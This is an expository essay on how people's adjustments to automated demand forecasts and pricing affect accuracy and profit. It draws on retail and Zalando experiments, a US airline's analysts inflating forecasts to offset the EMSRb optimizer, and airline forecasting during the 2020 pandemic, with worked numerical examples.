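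The two experiments also involved different algorithms and different decisions, and either difference could explain the opposite results. The experiments therefore don't establish that people should change forecasts and leave decisions to the software.

The second experiment covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants. According to Kesavan and colleagues' web appendix, about two-thirds of the net gain came from the tenth of products that had earned the most the year before, and nearly all of it came from the top fifth. In some of the less profitable groups, the merchants' changes reduced profit. Forecasts improved for the more profitable half of the products and, if anything, got worse for the other half. An average accuracy score that counts every product equally would have left out much of the merchants' contribution.

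At Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, an algorithm sets discounts and managers can replace them with larger ones. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which the company secretly blocked some of the managers' discounts. Several of the researchers worked at Zalando.

The first experiment covered about 33,000 products for 15 days and included only the half of the managers' discounts that the software expected to do worst. Blocking them raised prices by 30 percent and cut revenue by 60 percent, but increased profit by 237 percent. The percentage increase in profit is so large probably because these products were making very little profit at the managers' prices.

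The second experiment covered 650,000 products for 13 days and blocked every discount the managers proposed for products in the test group. Revenue on the discounted products fell by 38 percent, with no clear effect on profit. Blocking the better half of the discounts reduced profit, so some of the managers' decisions were worth keeping. Two weeks is also a short test for clothes that go out of fashion, because if a manager cuts a price to clear stock that would otherwise be hard to sell at the end of the season, some of the benefit comes after the experiment has ended.

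### When the software improves

The forecasting software at the four companies Fildes and colleagues studied was not very good. At the retailer, its forecasts were less accurate on average than assuming that sales would match the latest week's, even for products whose forecasts nobody changed. Some of the improvements people made at these companies may therefore have corrected errors that better software would avoid.

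Machine learning can take account of weather, prices and promotions that older software ignored. Revilla, Saenz and Seifert (2023), in *Human Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, ran a field experiment in retailing with such a system. People helped most with forecasts made far in advance when uncertainty was low, and least with short-term forecasts when uncertainty was high. An airline analyst entering next year's trade-fair dates is closer to the first case, and one reacting to a sudden jump in this week's bookings is closer to the second.

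People don't immediately stop changing forecasts when the software improves. In *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026) examined about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer switching from a traditional forecasting model to an AI system. The retailer's staff made larger changes to the AI forecasts than to the old ones, but their changes shrank as the forecasts improved.

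Developers are now also trying to automate the changes people make to forecasts. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system in which a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, revises a statistical forecast within set limits and must give evidence for each revision. *JudgeCast* (2026) reports that another such system sometimes moved a forecast in the wrong direction or changed one that was already nearly right.

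### Why some changes help and others don't

People can improve a forecast when they have information the software lacks. While a new car is under warranty, its owner gets replacement parts through a dealer, so an outside retailer has no sales history for those parts. The dealers buy from the parts makers, whose staff know which parts are selling. The merchants in Kesavan and Kushwaha's experiment could ask those staff.

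That knowledge has to outweigh the errors people introduce. If ε is the software's forecast minus actual demand, and η is the change a person makes, the new error is ε + η. Its variance, a measure of how widely the errors spread, is

Var(ε) + Var(η) + 2 Cov(ε, η)

The second term is the extra variation the person introduces. The third is negative if the person tends to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. In the second car-parts experiment, the merchants' changes improved the forecasts because they added 2,361 to the variance through the second term but removed 4,130 through the third. With weaker information, the same merchants could have made the forecasts worse.

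Many changes to automated forecasts are reactions to random movements in sales. Fildes and Goodwin watched forecasters examine the latest movements closely while often ignoring older data. The forecasters explained every rise and fall, and their explanations made them too confident. One explanation was that customers had stocked up before a price increase, but had not done so the previous year because interest rates were high. Fildes and colleagues cite a 1995 experiment by Lim and O'Connor in which people kept making unhelpful changes even while a screen showed that the changes were costing them money.

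Optimism can explain why raising a forecast is riskier than lowering it. Staff who are planning a promotion want it to succeed, and their colleagues in sales are enthusiastic too. More than a third of the manufacturers' upward changes were in the wrong direction. When they raised a forecast after a change in the wrong direction, they were wrong again 43 percent of the time. This suggests that they hadn't simply mistaken the month of a promotion, because their next forecast should then usually have been right.

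Some forecasters seem to make changes to show that they are doing their job. Fildes and Goodwin compare the smallest changes to leaving a calling card. A consultant told them that people in review meetings change more of the early forecasts than the later ones, by which point they are tired and feel they have done enough to justify the meeting. This is an anecdote, but a company could easily test it by shuffling the order in which products are reviewed.

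People may also stop trusting software after seeing it make a mistake. *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?* cites a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who called this algorithm aversion and considered it an error. McKinley and colleagues found, in the laboratory and the field, that people reacted more strongly to poor forecasts if they came from AI. In the laboratory, the AI label made no significant difference by itself. The researchers think people expect more of AI and so are more disappointed when it fails.

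### Limiting the changes

Small changes often do harm, so Fildes and colleagues tested a ban on them, along with other rules, on later forecasts from the same four companies. The table shows the average error under each rule.

| Rule | Manufacturers, raised | Manufacturers, lowered | Retailer, raised | Retailer, lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore all changes | 32.3% | 52.6% | 30.3% | 35.2% |
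| Accept all changes | 42.5% | 29.8% | 47.7% | 23.6% |
| Cancel the smaller half | 45.1% | 36.0% | 47.3% | 27.0% |
| Average the two forecasts | 38.1% | 49.3% | 38.5% | 27.8% |
| Reweight using past results | 32.9% | 28.6% | 27.4% | 18.9% |

Canceling the smaller changes did not help, because it removed many small reductions that were right and kept the large, mistaken increases that caused most of the damage. Banning small changes might still save time, though it could make people less willing to use the software. In a 2018 paper, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly.

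Averaging the software's forecast with the changed one halves every change. This helped when staff raised forecasts but hurt when they lowered them. The formula for the variance shows why halving works well for people who overreact but poorly for people whose changes are well judged. Suppose the software's errors have a standard deviation of 20 and a person's changes have a standard deviation of 10. If the changes have a weak correlation of −0.2 with the errors, accepting them in full raises the standard deviation of the errors to 20.5, while halving them lowers it to 19.6. If the correlation is −0.6, accepting them in full lowers it to 16.1, while halving them lowers it only to 17.5.

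The last rule in the table uses past results to estimate how much weight to give each company's changes. It did best overall, but for the manufacturers' increases its average error was only about as low as that of the software's unchanged forecasts. The weights may also stop working if forecasters learn about them and exaggerate their changes to compensate.

*Investigating the added value of integrating human judgement* compares restricting people's changes to forecasts with using those changes as an input to the statistical model. Using them as an input improved accuracy in every scenario and led to higher profit than restricting them.

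Zalando could instead block individual changes, because the software's predictions had correctly separated many of the bad discounts from the good ones. But this means using the software's forecast to judge someone who disagrees with it. It could block a correct change by a manager who knows about a new fashion that the software has missed.

Companies can also require a written reason for every change and later check whether the change helped, as *Against Your Better Judgment?* (2007) recommends. In a survey by Fildes and Goodwin, 69 percent of companies claimed to record their reasons, but none of the four companies the researchers studied did so effectively. Nobody has tested this rule on the four companies' data because there were no usable reasons. Its most certain benefit is that the company would learn which kinds of information were worth acting on.

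### How airlines differ

An airline could not safely adopt the lesson that lowering a forecast is usually right. Suppose an analyst lowers the full-fare forecast for the 100-seat flight in the earlier example from 30 to 24. Littlewood's rule then protects 26 seats instead of 32, and discount customers buy the other 74. If 35 people want the full fare, the airline records only 26 sales. The analyst's forecast of 24 then looks more accurate than the software's 30, although 30 was closer to actual demand. Shops also fail to record some demand when they run out of stock, but airlines deliberately close cheaper fares every day.

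Airlines also have far more forecasts. The food company in Fildes and colleagues' study sold a few hundred products, and its staff changed 91 percent of the forecasts. The retailer's four forecasters had more than 26,000 forecasts to make each week and changed about 8 percent. United's old system made nearly 8 million a day. Airline analysts therefore often change a whole market at once, so each good or bad change affects many flights.

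At an airline, the value of each change also depends on the optimizer. In the trade-fair example, raising the forecast gained $287 if the analyst was right and lost $255 if the fair made no difference. The manufacturers' staff were right about 74 percent of their larger increases and 55 percent of their smaller ones. At the first rate, airline analysts would gain about $146 a flight on average, and at the second, $43. Both figures are too high, because the manufacturers' mistakes include cases where demand fell below the software's forecast, which would cost an airline more than $255.

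Even $146 is only about 0.7 percent of the flight's revenue. The US Airways experiment produced an estimate of up to 3 percent for the analysts' contribution. That is possible if the software's forecasts were often badly wrong or if the analysts' best work was on flights where a correction was worth much more. The 4.92 percent gain at the car-parts chain does not strongly support that figure, because it is a percentage of profit and the corresponding rise in revenue could be much smaller.

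## A large US airline whose analysts inflated demand forecasts

Researchers mostly judged staff at the manufacturers and retailers by whether their changes brought forecasts closer to sales. At the large US airline that Hortaçsu and colleagues studied, analysts raised forecasts well above actual demand, and simulations suggest that the airline earned slightly more as a result.

The researchers had access to far more than airlines normally show outsiders, including bookings for 300,000 flights on 470 domestic routes between August 2018 and August 2019. They also had the filed fares, the forecasts, the analysts' adjustments, every click on the airline's website, and the code that set the booking limits. In a January 2023 version of the paper, Hortaçsu and colleagues note that the airline stayed anonymous and had the right to delete any confidential information it had supplied. The *Quarterly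 Journal of Economics* published the final version in 2024.

### Separate departments for fares and forecasts

Three departments supplied the inputs for the airline's booking limits. Network planning chose the routes, schedules and aircraft. The pricing department filed a set of fares for each route and departure date. The revenue management department forecast how many people would buy at each fare. EMSRb, the rule of thumb the airline had used for more than 25 years, then combined the fares, forecasts and capacity to calculate the limits for each flight. On the routes in the study, the process used about 50 million inputs a day.

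The revenue management department could easily undo the pricing department's work. If a competitor offered a $50 fare, pricing could file a matching fare. But if revenue management was forecasting strong demand at higher fares, EMSRb would put no seats on sale at $50.

Sometimes the two departments used different fares. Suppose the pricing department raises its lowest fare from $100 to $150, but revenue management's system still lists it as $100. EMSRb might release only one seat at that fare because the listed fare is so low. Customers then find only one seat at $150, although EMSRb might have released several if the system had listed the correct fare. Hortaçsu and colleagues found such mismatches in 11.7 percent of seat allocations.

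The airline also set its lowest fares too low, which was a more widespread problem. A manager told the researchers that the pricing department chose fares without using the airline's own demand estimates. According to those estimates, demand at the lowest fare on file was inelastic in 98 percent of the sample, meaning that a higher price would have raised revenue despite losing some customers.

The estimates were crude, so the true share may differ. All domestic routes shared six sets of demand parameters, and a small route with one flight a day could have the same set as the airline's busiest and most competitive route.

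### Why EMSRb can sell seats too cheaply

EMSRb divides up scarce seats, so it does little to stop an airline selling too cheaply when seats are plentiful. Suppose 40 people would buy a ticket on a 100-seat flight at $100, and 30 of them would still buy at $150. The airline would earn $4,500 by charging $150 and $4,000 by charging $100. But EMSRb protects only about 28 seats for the $150 fare and leaves 72 on sale at $100, so all 40 customers pay $100.

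It also tends to undervalue seats when they are scarce, partly because it ignores customers who would switch to another of the airline's flights and assumes that the airline sets its limits only once. In practice, the airline can raise the price of an unsold seat if bookings are strong and lower it if they are weak, which makes the seat more valuable to hold.

Forecasts based on past sales can make the underpricing worse over time. *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) analyzes what happens when an airline ignores that cheap seats attract customers who would have paid more. The airline then records fewer full-fare sales, lowers its forecast of full-fare demand, and protects fewer seats on the next flight, which puts even more cheap seats on sale.

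Suppose an airline sells seats on a 100-seat flight at $400 and $160. On every departure, 50 people who will pay only $160 book first. The next 40 would pay $400 but will take the $160 fare if it is still open. For simplicity, the airline protects as many seats as it sold at $400 on the previous departure. It starts by protecting 40 seats, one for each person willing to pay $400.

| Departure | Seats protected | Sold at $160 | Sold at $400 | Revenue |
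|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 60 | 30 | $21,600 |
| 2 | 30 | 70 | 20 | $19,200 |
| 3 | 20 | 80 | 10 | $16,800 |
| 4 | 10 | 90 | 0 | $14,400 |

On the first departure, the discount limit is 60 but only 50 discount customers turn up, so ten full-fare customers get the $160 fare. The airline records 30 full-fare sales instead of 40, and the decline begins. Unconstraining doesn't help, because the $400 fare never sells out, so its records show no missing demand.

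The airline would do best to protect 50 seats. The $160 fare would then close just before the second group arrived, all 40 of them would pay $400, and the flight would earn $24,000 with ten seats empty. An analyst could achieve this by raising the forecast from 40 to 50. The forecast would be 25 percent too high, but the airline would earn $2,400 more than with the correct one. If the analyst did the same before every departure, the airline would keep recording 40 full-fare sales and the spiral would never start.

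The same increase would not reverse a spiral already under way. Once recorded sales had fallen to 30, raising the forecast by 25 percent would protect only about 38 seats, and full-fare sales would fall again. The analyst would need to raise the forecast by 67 percent.

In an earlier conference paper with the same title, Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004) gave an example in which updating the forecast from sales did more harm than the original modeling error. The flight had 100 seats, and the discount fare was 70 percent of the full fare. The best policy was to protect 95 seats, but the airline's incorrect model of its customers gave 70. As the airline kept updating its forecast, the number of protected seats fell over many departures to the worst possible level, and the airline earned less than if it had kept protecting 70.

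The large US airline may have been less exposed to this simple form of the spiral because its forecasts estimated how many people would buy at each price, which partly allowed for customers who pay less when they can. Hortaçsu and colleagues cite the spiral as one reason EMSRb can underprice seats, but they don't measure whether it occurred at the airline.

### How analysts inflated the forecasts

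Analysts adjusted the forecasts every seven days after looking at how recent flights had sold. They could make seven kinds of adjustment, according to the January 2023 version of the paper by Hortaçsu and colleagues. Most often, they multiplied the forecasts for several routes and departure dates by the same number.

As a result, forecasts were initially too high for 93 percent of flights. (An October 2022 version by Hortaçsu and colleagues gave 79 percent.) The average excess ranged from 25 percent of actual bookings long before departure to 7 percent close to departure. The researchers compared forecasts with bookings at the price on sale at the time, so they did not have to guess how many people would have bought fares that were closed.

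A manager at the airline told Hortaçsu and colleagues by email that analysts inflated forecasts to make up for the flaws in EMSRb. The researchers call this a kludge, a fix that compensates for a bad design without removing it. Analysts could not rewrite EMSRb or change the fare menu, but they could raise the forecast, which made EMSRb assign seats a higher value and close cheap fares sooner. At the manufacturers, inflated forecasts often came from simple optimism instead.

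The inflation shrank as departure approached, which fits this explanation. EMSRb undervalues seats most when the airline still has many chances to change its limits, so the forecasts need less inflation closer to departure. But honest mistakes would probably shrink too, because analysts have more bookings to go on by then. One manager's account also isn't enough to establish what every analyst intended.

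Inflating the forecasts seems to have raised some prices that were too low. By the airline's own estimates, demand would have been inelastic for 98 percent of the sample if it had sold every ticket at the lowest fare on file. At the prices it charged, the figure was 38 percent. The inflated forecasts don't explain the whole difference, because unexpectedly strong bookings also closed some of the cheapest fares.

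### Simulating more accurate forecasts

To find out how the inflated forecasts affected revenue, the researchers needed a better estimate of demand than the airline's, so they made their own from searches and bookings on 140 routes where no other airline flew nonstop. They estimated that leisure travelers were, on average, about five times as sensitive to price as business travelers. They then simulated 10,000 flights for each route and departure date, using the airline's own method for setting booking limits, and changed one department's inputs at a time.

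In one set of simulations, they multiplied all the airline's forecasts by 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. In another, they left the forecasts alone and removed every fare at which demand was inelastic according to the revenue management department. The table shows the changes from the airline's actual practice. A traveler's benefit is the most that person would have paid minus the price.

| Change | Revenue | Tickets sold | Leisure travelers' benefit | Business travelers' benefit |
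|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts cut to 75% of their level | −0.5% | +0.4% | +1.8% | −0.4% |
| Forecasts cut to 50% | −0.9% | +0.8% | +3.4% | −0.8% |
| Forecasts cut to 25% | −1.3% | +1.1% | +4.9% | −1.1% |
| Lowest fares removed | −0.9% | −8.1% | −22.1% | +0.4% |

With lower forecasts, the airline sold more cheap tickets early and had fewer seats left for business travelers, who would have paid more. Doubling the forecasts had the opposite effect and raised revenue by about 1 percent. Tripling them did about as well on average, but the results varied more from route to route.

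None of these simulations used an accurate forecast. Multiplying a forecast by 0.75 makes it about 6 percent too low if it was 25 percent too high, and about 20 percent too low if it was 7 percent too high. Accurate forecasts would presumably have reduced the airline's revenue by less than 0.5 percent, or $25 million a year for an airline with $5 billion in annual revenue. That would be a good return on multiplying some forecasts by a single number, though it is well below the US Airways estimate of up to 3 percent for its analysts' work.

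Such large changes in the forecasts had small effects because they often left the same fare on sale. In the example with $100 and $150 fares, raising the forecast by 25 percent increases the number of protected seats from about 28 to 35. That still leaves 65 seats at $100 for 40 customers, so nobody pays more. The airline's fares were also far apart, so even when EMSRb's estimate of a seat's value changed by more than $100, the price customers saw changed only about 20 percent of the time.

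Removing the lowest fares raised revenue on only nine of the 140 routes, though it should have helped if those fares were really too low. The revenue management department's estimates were wrong, so the simulation also removed some fares that were worth offering. The same correction reduced revenue by 5 percent in the October 2022 version by Hortaçsu and colleagues, which covered 39 routes, compared with 0.9 percent across the 140 routes. Both versions found a loss, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

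The researchers also changed their interpretation. In an early seminar abstract, Hortaçsu and colleagues said the teams did not account for one another's biases as well as they could have. In the January 2023 version, they said each department was responding as well as it could to the other and to EMSRb. In the final version, they make the narrower claim that the airline's inputs earned more than the less biased ones they tried.

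Both interpretations are defensible because the differences in revenue were so small. The analysts did better than they would have with lower forecasts, but they could have raised revenue by about 1 percent more by doubling their forecasts. They may have held back partly because the airline also judged them on forecast accuracy. According to the October 2022 version, analysts quickly lowered forecasts that were more than 50 percent too high. The accuracy measure may therefore have discouraged higher forecasts that would have raised revenue, but it also kept the forecasts usable for other purposes.

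### How far the result applies

The simulations left out routes where another airline also flew nonstop. The analysts inflated forecasts most on those routes, where inflation was 8.1 percent higher on average. An airline that closes its cheap fares early on such a route may send customers to its rival.

The rival might also change its prices in response, which the simulations did not include. Betancourt, Hortaçsu and colleagues show in *Revenue Management with Competition* that an airline may try to get its rival to sell out first so that it can charge more for its own remaining seats. Holding back more seats could then be worth more than on a route without competition. But they also find that competition can push prices inefficiently low, so the best amount of forecast inflation could be higher or lower than on the 140 routes.

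The simulations also simplified the treatment of connecting passengers by removing seats for them at a fixed rate, whatever the price. The researchers did not model a procedure the airline ran on top of EMSRb that partly corrected for network demand, and they say they may have undervalued seats as a result. They also did not use the sales from each simulated flight to update the next forecast, so if inflation helped prevent a downward spiral at the airline, it was worth more than the simulations suggest.

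Inflating forecasts could be a mistake at another airline that uses EMSRb. In the simulation by Rennie and colleagues, plain EMSRb already protected too many seats, so raising a forecast reduced revenue.

### Does a uniform increase need an analyst?

A program could multiply every forecast by 1.25 as easily as an analyst could. An airline would still have to choose the multiplier, but it could do that by testing several values on randomly chosen routes, without asking analysts to judge each market.

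Making the same increase on every flight helps on some flights and loses money on others. On the flight in the spiral example, protecting 50 seats instead of 40 gained $2,400 because only 50 discount customers turned up. If 70 had turned up, the $160 fare would have closed before the higher-paying customers arrived, even with 40 seats protected. Protecting ten more would then have left ten seats empty and lost $1,600. The airline would come out ahead overall only if more than 40 percent of its flights were like the one with 50 discount customers.

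An analyst who could tell the two kinds of flight apart would do better. A program could also tell them apart, because the airline already forecasts discount demand, but EMSRb doesn't use that forecast when it calculates how many seats to protect from discount customers. Newer methods, such as the hybrid forecasting in Weatherford's simulations, also address the problem more directly than multiplying every forecast.

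The analysts' adjustments for the season and date of a flight are easier to defend. Without them, the airline's model would have predicted the same demand for the Wednesday before Thanksgiving as for a Wednesday in early February. The simulations kept these date-specific corrections and scaled them along with everything else, so the results don't show how much revenue the corrections added or what would have happened without analysts. Better software could also learn the regular seasonal patterns, and analysts would then handle only events that have no precedent in the data.

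Better forecasts alone would not have raised the airline's revenue much. In the October 2022 version, Hortaçsu and colleagues ran EMSRb with their own, more detailed demand estimates for each route, and revenue rose by less than 2 percent. EMSRb still did not account for the airline's other flights and often made the same low fares available.

Replacing EMSRb had a much larger effect. In the final version of their paper, Hortaçsu and colleagues simulated a dynamic program that set prices accounting for later price changes and the airline's other flights on the route. It raised revenue by 13 percent. Leisure travelers' benefit rose by 9 percent because early prices were lower, while business travelers' benefit fell by 29 percent.

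The 13 percent is probably more than a real airline could gain. The program used the same demand estimates that generated the simulated customers, so its model of demand was exactly right, while EMSRb used the airline's flawed forecasts. The simulation also covered only routes with one or two flights a day. Routes with more flights had an average of 40 billion possible combinations of seats and time remaining, too many for the researchers to solve. The systems that connect airlines to travel agents also require a fixed list of fares, which limits the prices a new program could set.

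An airline that replaces its optimizer also has to find and remove the forecast inflation that made up for the old optimizer's errors. Suppose new software correctly protects ten more seats than the forecast on the flight in the spiral example. With an accurate forecast of 40, it protects 50 seats and the flight earns $24,000. If analysts keep raising the forecast to 50, it protects 60 seats and the flight earns $22,400. Managers comparing the two systems could blame the new software for a loss caused by the analysts' old correction.

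## When demand forecasts collapsed in 2020

US airlines carried 3.0 million passengers in April 2020, down from 76.1 million in April 2019, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Preliminary Air Traffic Data, April 2020* (2020). It was the lowest monthly total since records began in 1974. A US airline that expected as many passengers as a year earlier would typically have forecast about 25 times the actual number. By comparison, forecasts at the airline that Hortaçsu and colleagues studied were on average 7 to 25 percent too high.

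Air travel collapsed within two months. In February, passenger numbers were still 6.7 percent higher than a year before, but in March they were down 51 percent. Worldwide, traffic fell 94.3 percent in April, according to the airlines' trade association, IATA (2020). Domestic traffic in China, where the outbreak began, had partly recovered by then and was down 67 percent, compared with 85 percent in February.

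US airlines canceled 41.3 percent of their scheduled domestic flights in April 2020, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Air Travel Consumer Report* (2020). The previous record was 20.2 percent, in September 2001. The April figure understates the cuts because it excludes flights that airlines removed from their schedules more than a week before departure. Airlines scheduled 331,238 flights that month, less than half as many as in March.

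*The First 100 Days* (Garrow, 2020) points out that airlines also grounded their fleets after the attacks of September 2001, but before 2020 they had never had to cut capacity by 80 to 90 percent for months. An analyst can delete a bad fortnight from the booking history, but the pandemic disrupted traffic for years. In 2021, worldwide domestic traffic was still 28 percent below its 2019 level and international traffic was 75.5 percent below, according to Aviation Week's *IATA*. In 2022, the gaps were about 20 and 38 percent, according to IATA (2023).

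### How the collapse broke the systems

Comparisons with past years failed first. Dave Bartels, who ran pricing and revenue management at United, called historical data "pretty useless" at an industry summit in November 2020, according to Aviation Week's *Crisis Changes Airline Booking Trends; Pent-Up Demand Awaits Opportunities To Travel*. Demand was close to normal in some markets and had almost disappeared in others, so United couldn't correct its forecasts by cutting them all by the same percentage.

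Flight cancellations then corrupted the new data. If an airline cancels Monday's flight and moves its 40 passengers to Tuesday, the records may show no demand on Monday and 40 extra customers on Tuesday, even though no passenger's preferred day has changed. No-show rates were also abnormal, which made the overbooking calculation unreliable.

People also booked later. The lead time was 80 days at the start of the pandemic and 30 days when traffic was very low, according to Garrow's *Innovations in Airline Revenue Management Since 2020* (2022). By early 2021 it was around 10 days, according to INFORMS's *Airline response to COVID-19* (2021). Suppose a flight normally has 60 percent of its bookings by a month before departure. If it has 12 bookings at that point, the system predicts a total of 20. But if only 20 percent of customers now book that early, the total will be 60, and the airline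 may sell seats too cheaply because its forecast is too low.

Many late customers were also now holidaymakers or people visiting relatives, rather than business travelers, and were waiting to see whether they would be allowed to travel. Some of them paid more than airlines expected. Alex Matson of Alaska Airlines described leisure travelers with unspent travel credits and saved-up vacation who cared less about price than usual (Garrow, Lurkin and Marla, 2022, *Airline OR Innovations Soar During COVID-19 Recovery*).

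The right correction to a forecast depends on whether the mix of customers has changed or each kind of customer is behaving differently. Garg, Shukla and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution Shift in Airline Customer Behavior during COVID-19*, tried to separate these two changes at a major airline and identify which customers had changed. A forecast of total bookings can't do this, because until shortly before departure, bookings look the same whether business travelers have stopped booking or are booking later.

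Schedules changed too fast for new forecasts to stabilize. Eric Ruhlin, who managed United's revenue decision support, told a conference that the airline kept flights on sale until it knew how many it could operate, then cut the schedule. Each cut moved passengers onto the remaining flights and changed the number of seats available for the optimizer to allocate.

Even a correct forecast could lead to poor prices. When most seats will fly empty, bid prices fall towards zero and the system opens its cheapest fares. The consulting firm BCG warned in 2020 that cheap fares were pointless when there was no demand to stimulate, and advised companies to set criteria for overriding their systems. Belobaba, quoted by INFORMS, said that with so many empty seats, protecting them mattered less than estimating how many customers would have paid more than the lowest fare.

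### How long a forecast stays wrong

Exponential smoothing, a simple forecasting method, shows why systems could not just wait for new data. After each week, the forecast becomes

new forecast = α × latest bookings + (1 − α) × old forecast

where α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the latest week. Suppose a weekly flight normally gets 100 bookings. Demand drops to 5 for twelve weeks, then recovers to 60. The table shows the forecast going into each week with a slow setting, a fast setting, and the slow setting with the twelve crisis weeks left out.

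| Week | Actual bookings | Slow (α = 0.2) | Fast (α = 0.5) | Slow, crisis weeks excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 5 | 81 | 53 | 100 |
| 5 | 5 | 44 | 11 | 100 |
| 9 | 5 | 21 | 5 | 100 |
| 13 | 60 | 12 | 5 | 100 |
| 14 | 60 | 21 | 33 | 92 |
| 17 | 60 | 40 | 57 | 76 |
| 21 | 60 | 52 | 60 | 67 |

After twelve weeks of nearly empty flights, the slow forecast is still more than twice the actual bookings. When demand recovers, the same forecast is 48 bookings too low, and eight weeks later it is still 8 too low. Real systems are more complicated, but this pace is realistic. During the first lockdown, the software company PROS wrote in *COVID Task Force 2* that its forecaster generally took 8 to 16 weeks to learn. With α at 0.2, the forecast in this example closes 83 percent of the gap in 8 weeks and 97 percent in 16.

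The fast setting looks much better here, but it also reacts more to chance. If demand is steady and weekly bookings vary randomly with a standard deviation of 10, the slow forecast has a standard deviation of 3.3 and the fast one 5.8. PROS pointed out that its software also used current bookings to learn seasonal patterns, so faster learning in spring 2020 would have depressed the forecast for spring 2021.

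Excluding the crisis weeks protects the seasonal pattern, but that is enough only if demand returns to its old level. In the example, demand returns to only 60, so the forecast is 40 too high when the recovery begins. Someone has to lower it by hand or find another signal of how much demand has returned.

How much these errors cost depends on how full the planes are. On the earlier 100-seat flight, with fares of $400 and $160, a full-fare forecast of 30 protects 32 seats and sets the discount limit at 68. If only 3 full-fare and 40 discount customers turn up, the bad forecast costs nothing because everyone gets a seat. But if the airline sells only 60 seats to keep passengers apart, as some airlines did in 2020, the discount limit falls to 28. The airline then turns away 12 discount customers, losing $1,920 in fares, while 29 of the 60 seats stay empty.

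A forecast that is too low can cost more once demand returns. If full-fare demand is back to 30 but the forecast is still 10, the airline protects only 12 seats for full-fare passengers. If there are plenty of discount customers, it earns about $2,800 less on the flight than it would with the right forecast.

### What airlines did

Many airlines went back to forecasting demand by hand, according to INFORMS. Most of the evidence comes from what managers said at industry events. *How COVID-19 is impacting and reshaping the airline industry* (Garrow and Lurkin, 2021) describes one such event, an October 2020 conference with panelists from 11 airlines. Bartels said that United was working "a lot more manually". Ruhlin gave a reason, quoted in *Q. Can we manage demand in COVID-19 world?* (Yeoman, 2021): "we believe our analysts can do a better job than the system". United's system had no data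 on infections, travel restrictions or the uncertain schedule, while analysts could read the news.

United Airlines later said its early response to having too many seats was to "turn off" the forecasts. Managers rarely said what their analysts changed instead. The analysts could have set minimum bid prices, closed cheap fare classes or entered new forecasts, and each would have had different effects once demand recovered. For example, a minimum bid price can stop pointless discounting on an empty flight, but it does not keep the airline from selling out too early when demand returns.

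Airlines also had to decide what to do with the 2020 data. When Alaska Airlines switched to a new system from the software company Amadeus that September, it loaded only a limited amount of history and left out the spring cancellations, according to Skift (2020). Amadeus kept its software's history of departed flights fixed at pre-pandemic data, which gave analysts a stable baseline to adjust.

Airlines using PROS's software usually had seven days to exclude abnormal bookings before it turned them into a statistical summary, and it did not store the full raw history. An airline that missed this deadline could restart the forecaster, which took a long time, or exclude data only from then on and accept some contamination from the earlier bookings. PROS recommended excluding whole date ranges for the affected markets, and still does. Jander's *How Airlines Keep Demand Forecasts Accurate in Turbulent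 Times* describes removing ten weeks of abnormally low demand and then raising the next quarter's forecasts by hand.

Amadeus also developed a way to combine old and new data. The company assumed that some patterns, such as the difference between Fridays and Tuesdays, would last through the pandemic, but that total demand, booking times and willingness to pay would change. Suppose a market used to average 50 bookings a flight, with 40 percent more on Fridays and 20 percent more in July. The old forecast for a Friday in July is 84. If recent sales across all departure dates are running at 30 percent of the old forecasts, the new forecast is 30 percent of 84, or about 25. The airline needs recent data only to estimate the 30 percent, which takes far fewer bookings than re-estimating every pattern.

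Other airlines looked for signals outside their booking records. Garrow and colleagues report that Lufthansa used infection and vaccination figures, while Southwest used the number of people passing through airport security. Alaska found that searches for "vaccine appointment" rose about a week before bookings did. Sabre, another software company, reported that adding flight searches to a model of the 250 largest North American markets cut its average error from 17.7 to 6.3 percent. However, the size of a whole market is much easier to predict than demand for one fare on one flight.

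Sometimes even flight searches would have given little warning of a jump in demand. When Britain put the Canary Islands back on its list of approved destinations, Ryanair's bookings rose from 2,000 to 28,000 a day, according to its executive Eddie Wilson, quoted by Aviation Week. An analyst who saw the announcement could close the cheapest fares immediately, while a system that learned from bookings would first have to sell some seats at those fares.

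Air Canada planned to return to automation in stages. It resumed using historical data for no-show forecasts once those forecasts were consistent and stable, and intended to do the same for demand forecasts, one market at a time. It also adapted a machine-learning model designed to find errors in the main system's forecasts and recommend corrections, which analysts could accept, change or ignore. Before the pandemic, the model had improved forecast accuracy by more than 25 percent on average across 60 origin-destination pairs. During the pandemic, Air Canada added artificial data representing different rates of recovery.

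A more radical proposal was to rely less on forecasts. Vinod (2021), in *An approach to adaptive robust revenue management with continuous demand management*, suggested that airlines constantly monitor measures such as yield and the number of customers turned away, then change prices, availability or capacity when results departed from plan. Vinod, who had been chief scientist at Sabre, wanted airlines to minimize their maximum regret instead of maximizing profit. Regret is the revenue lost compared with the best decision in hindsight.

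Suppose an airline can sell every seat on a 100-seat flight to discount customers at $160. If a quarantine rule ends, 30 customers will book late at $400, but if it stays, only 3 will.

| Seats protected | Revenue if rule stays | Revenue if rule ends | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $16,720 | $16,720 | $6,480 |
| 19 | $14,160 | $20,560 | $2,640 |
| 30 | $12,400 | $23,200 | $4,320 |

Protecting 19 seats avoids a very bad result, though it is never the best choice in hindsight. An airline that knew the rule had more than a 40 percent chance of ending would earn more on average by protecting 30 seats. Protecting 19 makes sense only when nobody can give a credible estimate of that chance, as was often the case in 2020. *Airline revenue planning and the COVID-19 pandemic*, a later paper on this approach, says that airlines still need to apply it in practice to learn its true benefits.

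### Did the manual work raise revenue?

No published study appears to have measured whether analysts' interventions in 2020 raised revenue. Ruhlin said United believed its analysts could do better than the system, but gave no comparison. Revenue had changed too much for a useful comparison with the previous year, as in Air Canada's forecasting test.

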